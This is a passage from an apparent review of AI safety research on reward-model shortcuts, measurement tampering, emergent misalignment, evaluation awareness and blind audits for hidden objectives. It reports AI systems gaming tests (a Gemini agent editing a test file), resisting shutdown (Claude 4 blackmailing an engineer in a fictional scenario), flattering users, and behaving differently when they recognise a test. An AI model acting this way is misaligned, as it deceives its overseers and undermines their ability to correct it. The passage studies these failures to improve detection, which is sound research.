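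Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. After they trained a language model for helpfulness against an ensemble of reward models, about half of its answers were lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data were lists, and these were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them would not have revealed the problem. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the researchers rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

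Later work confirms that pretraining affects how reward models score answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The researchers traced the difference to the original language models and reproduced it in reward models they trained themselves. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favour text written by their own base model, whatever comparisons they were trained on. An ensemble built on different base models may therefore be more diverse than one that varies only the seed,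 though its members can still share errors from the human comparisons.

### Length, style and flattery

Contrastive tests can measure how much a reward model relies on a suspected shortcut. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then had the model rewrite each result back into a plain version and compared the two rewritten answers, so that both would contain traces of rewriting.

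Four reward models scored the list-like version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. People liked lists nearly as much, so these preferences aren't necessarily faults. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in more than half of cases. The human figures come from 100 pairs per feature, so each is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

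Part of the cause was visible in the training data, where if only one of two answers was structured as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse. Its average disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. To test for flattery, they used questions each reward model could answer correctly and added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model favoured agreeing with the user.

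| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (ranking leader) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The newer models are better than DeBERTa, but even the best one chose a mistaken user's answer in about a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen the right one.

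Length bias has reversed in several newer reward models. Fein and colleagues had five models compare incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with short and long correct ones. DeBERTa favoured long answers, as earlier research would predict. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove that preference, were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was long. All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

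Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction p in the reward model's activations h that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

In DeBERTa, this approach reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach worked for doubt but not for flattery, because it also made the reward models less likely to reward agreement with users who were right.

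Correcting one bias in a reward model can also lead the language model trained on it to exploit another, much as correcting for one shortcut in the UrbanCars images increased reliance on the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that length and flattery are closely linked inside reward models, and that a language model trained to exploit one also shows more of the other.

Written principles don't necessarily prevent a reward model from learning a proxy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of a language model that was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages flattery, but the reward model still gave flattery a positive weight. Because this reward model scored answers on named behaviours, the researchers could see the weight and prevent it from being positive. Most reward models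 don't have a weight that can be read directly.

### Measurements that match the truth only on trusted data

A developer may replace human judgement with measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. An AI system can then earn the reward by interfering with the measurements, which is called measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying how to detect it. Each has a trusted part that is simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and there every measurement matches the truth. Each also has an untrusted part, where all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the desired outcome did not occur.

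One dataset contains short programs that may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, along with three measurements that check the vault's contents. A program can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock or change the function that prints the contents. The trusted examples don't distinguish the diamond being there from the measurements indicating that it is, so a detector trained on them could learn either.

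The detection methods therefore rely on additional assumptions. One method trains a probe on cases where the measurements contradict each other, assuming that failed tampering leaves the same traces inside a model as successful tampering. Another assumes that successful tampering looks less like the trusted examples than real success does. A third removes the direction for "all measurements are positive" from the activations before training a probe on trusted data.

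| Dataset | What a detector has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs acting on a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether it really makes the profit | The probe for contradictions did best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts edited according to rules | Whether a particular condition triggered the edits | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the truth |
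| Short functions with test cases | Whether the function is correct | No method did much better than the baselines |

On the stories, a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so the model's activations contained the information that the detectors failed to extract. A probe trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance. The task with functions is the most realistic of the four, but the models could barely predict the test results, which partly explains the failure on that task.

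Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained many kinds of detector to flag cases where a model's internal activity differed from its activity on trusted data. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee that an AI system will report what it believes. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every program in a training set as right or wrong. A system that reports what it believes and one that predicts what the engineer would say both earn full reward. They differ only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, a system has to reproduce those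 mistakes to earn the most reward.

The impossibility result assumes that, among systems that perform equally well, training is no more likely to produce one than another. Real training is biased, for example towards simple features, so it might still produce the honest system, though the proof rules out a guarantee that it will.

Current coding agents sometimes exploit their tests, so tampering is already a practical problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) checked agents' programs with extra tests hidden from the agents. Among the confirmed cases of cheating on clearly stated problems, only one passed all the hidden tests, after a Gemini model edited the test file. Hidden tests were therefore a good check here, but people reviewed only programs flagged by a detector, so they may have missed other cases.

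*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this reliance on flagged cases by planting a known weakness in each of 89 coding tasks and automatically recording whether an agent uses it. The planted weaknesses provide the missing counterexamples, but the automatic count covers only those weaknesses.

Language models can also be used to look for cheating. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the best of six models had an AUC of about 0.96. The four strongest were almost perfect at recognising tampering with the reward but did worst on a small set of cases in which an agent exploited a flaw in its environment. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35% of the innocent cases. Scoring a detector requires examples that somebody has already identified as cheating, so a high AUC doesn't show how well the detector would recognise tampering that its overseers don't understand.

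## Language model misbehaviour outside the evaluation set

Developers usually test a language model's safety by giving it prompts and having people or another model judge the replies. These prompts often resemble the ones in its safety training. Both sets may consist mostly of short chat messages, cover the same well-known dangers and word harmful requests in easily recognised ways. A model trained on such prompts could learn the intended rule, "don't help people cause harm", or a narrower one, "refuse when a chat message looks like this". Both rules produce the same replies in the evaluation, so developers can't tell from the score which one the model learned.

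*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind at Anthropic. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 used chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat. But when Claude 4 acted as an agent in a fictional company and read emails about its own shutdown, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the shutdown.

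### Where emergent misalignment appears

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original case, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The misbehaviour is broad but not uniform. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six open-weight models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data. They then tested the models on 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far it lay from the fine-tuning data inside the original model:

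distance = 1 − cos(activations for the prompt, average activations for the training prompts).

A language model rated how "evil" each reply was, from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and this rating averaged −0.73, so more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful replies. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. These figures describe averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so distance is a weaker guide to any single reply.

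Distance also fails to predict some large changes in ratings. When the researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the ratings for different versions of the same question varied by more than 50 points. An evaluation that includes only one version of each question could therefore easily miss a harmful reply.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned each model on harmful replies from one combination and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. An evaluation that covers dozens of topics but only asks for advice may therefore miss misalignment that appears mainly in other tasks.

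Because the misbehaviour appears only in some contexts, a remedy can remove it from the evaluation but leave it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to food. But when the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

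They also mixed insecure code with harmless chats, a remedy earlier research had proposed. They tested the resulting models on the standard questions, with and without a request to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
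| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The standard questions would have revealed almost no misbehaviour in either model. The code format provides the missing counterexamples, but a developer would think to try it only if they already suspected the insecure code.

Fine-tuning on harmless chats after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 such chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in code format, still about ten times the rate for the standard questions. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. It reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but system prompts that resembled the instruction could bring the misalignment back, sometimes even when they meant the opposite.

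### Harmless training data can cause local harm

Filtering out bad examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because a good answer in one situation can be a bad one in another. Advising a scientist to keep all research data is sensible, but advising an app developer to keep all users' personal data is not. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on about 1,000 harmless examples from one of three areas:

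- selecting animals by sex in farming, with a test on equal treatment of men and women;
- keeping and sharing research data or open-source code, with a test on privacy;
- factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, with a test on people's physical safety.

The table shows the share of misaligned answers from one of the models, Qwen3-8B. The last three rows are existing benchmarks with broader questions.

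| Test | Before fine-tuning | After farming data | After data-sharing examples | After descriptions of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 0.2% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 17.0% |
| Emergent misalignment questions | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| XSTest | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 6.2% |

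Each kind of training data worsened results most on the matching test, while results on the broad benchmarks barely changed. A failure confined to one area has little effect on a broad average, just as errors on a small group of images have little effect on overall accuracy.

These rates don't measure how often such failures would occur in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, then revised them to be more challenging. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the failure rates but left them well above those of the original models, so shared vocabulary was only part of the cause.

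Adding general safety examples to the privacy experiment did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. Adding good answers from the affected area did help, but a developer has to know which area that is. Askin and colleagues had more success with emergent misalignment, where good examples from almost any combination of topic and task brought the misalignment rate close to zero. But that rate is an average over a broad set of prompts, so it could hide a problem confined to a few of them.

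### Training on the test and training on reasons

After finding the blackmail problem, Anthropic tried several kinds of extra training. Kutasov and colleagues measured the results with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. One kind of training used similar dilemmas in which the agent refused to do anything wrong. The table shows how these and other training data affected Claude Sonnet 4.

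| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the replies with ethical reasoning by giving the model that wrote them additional instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The agent made the right choice in both sets of dilemmas, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from how it explained its choice.

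The advice data differed much more from the test, because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave and why. The model trained on the advice without this rewriting step still chose the harmful option 19% of the time.

The most important comparison used a separate automated audit with a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was also trained on test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Training on test-like dilemmas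 therefore made the test less informative without making the model much safer in general.

The experiment doesn't clearly show that reasons transfer and examples of good behaviour don't. The larger set of test-like dilemmas seems to have had the well-reasoned replies too, yet models trained on it still did worse in the audit than models trained on the advice. The difference between the advice and the test probably mattered as well, because a model can't learn to recognise the test from training data that look nothing like it.

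Kutasov and colleagues lowered a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The results come from one company's models, and the researchers say that their audits cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

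### Models that recognise a test

In all these experiments, a safety test can fail for the same reason as a set of X-rays in which every collapsed lung has a drain. Both lack the cases that would distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut. However, a model that detects drains gives the same answer whether a scan comes from a test set or an emergency patient, while a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. A single scan of an untreated collapsed lung can therefore expose the drain detector, but a new prompt on exactly the right topic may reveal nothing if the language model can tell that it is a test.

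*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The benchmark contains 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models read each record and answered up to five questions about its origin, such as whether the user seemed to need the answer. A record's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among each company's models, the newest one tested did best.

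Some of this success may have come from simple clues. About 76% of the test records were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so guessing "test" for every chat would give an AUC of about 0.60. The researchers also found that every model rated records written by some Claude models as more like real use. Which model wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use records. Their measurement of test recognition therefore also had a shortcut, which they reduced with a statistical correction.

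There is evidence that models notice tests unprompted, as well as recognising them when asked. According to the studies that Li and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs of one safety test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that doesn't mention the test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

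Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed a model's internal signal associated with being tested, and its behaviour on safety tests changed too. These results make it hard to dismiss test recognition as harmless. A model might behave better because it treats the situation as monitored, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

### What a finite test can prove

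Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite set of tests can't establish that such a model is aligned. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on clues that they are in a test.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some other situation.

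The claim follows because the two models in the third assumption have the same probability distribution over replies in the test. Their test results therefore also have the same distribution, so no analysis of those results can tell the models apart.

The theorem adds little to its third assumption, which almost states the conclusion. The proof also doesn't need a model that recognises tests, because the same argument applies to two X-ray classifiers that differ only on scans outside the test set. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional rather than as a universal impossibility. The result is useful because it specifies precisely what a developer would have to rule out. If something about the training made the third assumption false, passing the test could be enough.

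A second result in the paper is more informative because it limits how much behaviour can change. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test, measured in nats, and suppose tests and real use are equally likely. Then for any kind of reply,

difference in its probability between tests and real use ≤ √(2I).

If a model's observations don't distinguish tests from real use, I is zero and its behaviour can't differ between them. If a single clue correctly identifies tests and real use 80% of the time, I is about 0.19 nats and the bound is 62 percentage points. A model could then refuse a harmful request in 90% of tests but only 28% of the time in real use without violating the bound. The bound is only an upper limit, since a model may recognise every test and still behave the same.

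Making tests more realistic can lower I, but the bound covers everything the model responds to. If real users ask about subjects that the tests omit, the subject itself is a clue that the model is not being tested. The developer would then have to match the tests to real use in content as well as appearance, but the most dangerous situations may be too rare or too risky to reproduce.

### Removing an unwanted factor during fine-tuning

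Instead of searching for the missing cases, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. Their main example is insecure code written as if by a malicious programmer. Every training example teaches the task of writing such code, but also carries the same malicious character. GRASP has three steps:

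1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way and record the change ΔW in each of the adjusted weight matrices.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in ΔW, written u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

g_new = g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ.

This stops the second round of training from strengthening the pattern, but keeps whatever the original model had already learned about it.

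The method assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task consists of many different parts that push in different directions. It also assumes that the factor's push is much stronger than the average push of the task. If a is the average strength of the factor, M the size of the task's average push and r the number of independent parts in the task, then with enough data

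match between the pattern found and the true factor ≥ 1 − 2M/(a√r),

where 1 is a perfect match. With M = 0.2a and r = 16, the match is at least 0.9. With M = 2a, the lower limit is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a smaller model, it cut misalignment from bad medical advice to about a fifth. In a third test, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved the shift.

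These results are strong for a method without labels, but it is still impossible to find a shortcut from labelled data alone. GRASP assumes that the strongest shared pattern is the unwanted one. If the task is simple and new to the model, that pattern could be the task itself, so the researchers suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it.

One piece of evidence for their account has also weakened. They point out that the same insecure code caused no emergent misalignment when users asked for it for teaching purposes, and infer that the malicious character was responsible. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models trained on those teaching examples with prompts that mentioned a class, and found that 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The standard questions had missed this. GRASP's results need the same check, with prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

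### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to give the same answer to different versions of a question or across repeated attempts at it. It needs few or no human labels, and it might seem a good way to remove reliance on superficial cues. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven forms of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

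The outcome depended on the type of misbehaviour. In 80% of runs, two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Two reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. But all seven usually made sycophancy worse, reducing it in only 12–42% of runs. Consistency training made little difference overall on restaurant reviews where a word such as "ambiance" had predicted the rating in training.

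In the sycophancy experiment, the shortcut and the intended rule were completely correlated in the training data. The training examples showed the model confirming the answers of users who had correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which fits both "confirm what the user says" and "confirm what is correct". The test used wrong answers. A model that always agrees with the user is perfectly consistent, so rewarding consistency does not correct this behaviour.

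Africa and Mani prove when choosing among several answers does harm. If answers with higher scores are more likely to be bad, choosing the highest-scoring one makes bad answers more common, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with the user in 60% of its answers and always scores those answers higher than its others. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers raises the rate of wrong agreement to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%. If the model always scores those answers lower, the rate falls to 0.6³ ≈ 22%.

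This explains only part of the results, because much of the improvement in reward hacking and emergent misalignment also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on the models' own unfiltered answers.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a hidden objective into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on these beliefs and then to hide that it did so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal features and looked for revealing behaviour. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not discover the objective.

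Access to the training data was a large advantage because the data included documents describing the false beliefs. If a model's bad behaviour arose by accident, auditors may have no such documents to find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench* (2026) so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. Every version of the agent, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model, and most had one extra tool. Each version investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses per attempt. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

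| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with prompts from a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages, with prompts from a second AI model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of its replies, with prompts from a second AI model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second AI model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
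| Adjusting its activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by producing a wide variety of situations. One hidden behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, rarely appeared in ordinary chats. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said that they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent the counterexample it had lacked and led it to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

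Tools that read the model's activations helped in some cases but did worse overall. Their outputs sometimes contained the right clue, but the agent didn't understand it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Adjusting activations to encourage honesty worked less well than using no extra tool, because models then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

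The audits' success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no extra tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is closest to a model that becomes misaligned by accident, so a high success rate on one type is weak evidence that an audit would work in practice.

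An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by finding the words that fine-tuning made more likely. On the model from the audit by Marks and colleagues, these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false beliefs. Colour words appeared when the comparison used Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours applied only to answers in Spanish. An auditor can therefore use the tool without guessing the hidden objective, but may still need text that comes close enough to triggering it.

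Finding the general subject of a hidden behaviour is easier than finding exactly when it occurs. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models to imitate models with hidden behaviours, then gave the students' answers to a blind auditor. For one model, the auditor typically noticed support for animal welfare but missed that the model withheld information from users who might harm animals. A safety test based on the auditor's description could easily omit those users.

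The auditor also raised many false alarms. When it examined an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour, it correctly concluded there was none only about half the time. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour and the auditor detects 90% of those. Of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 475, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A flag is still worth following up, provided the developer tests for the specific behaviour and runs the same test on a model known not to have it.
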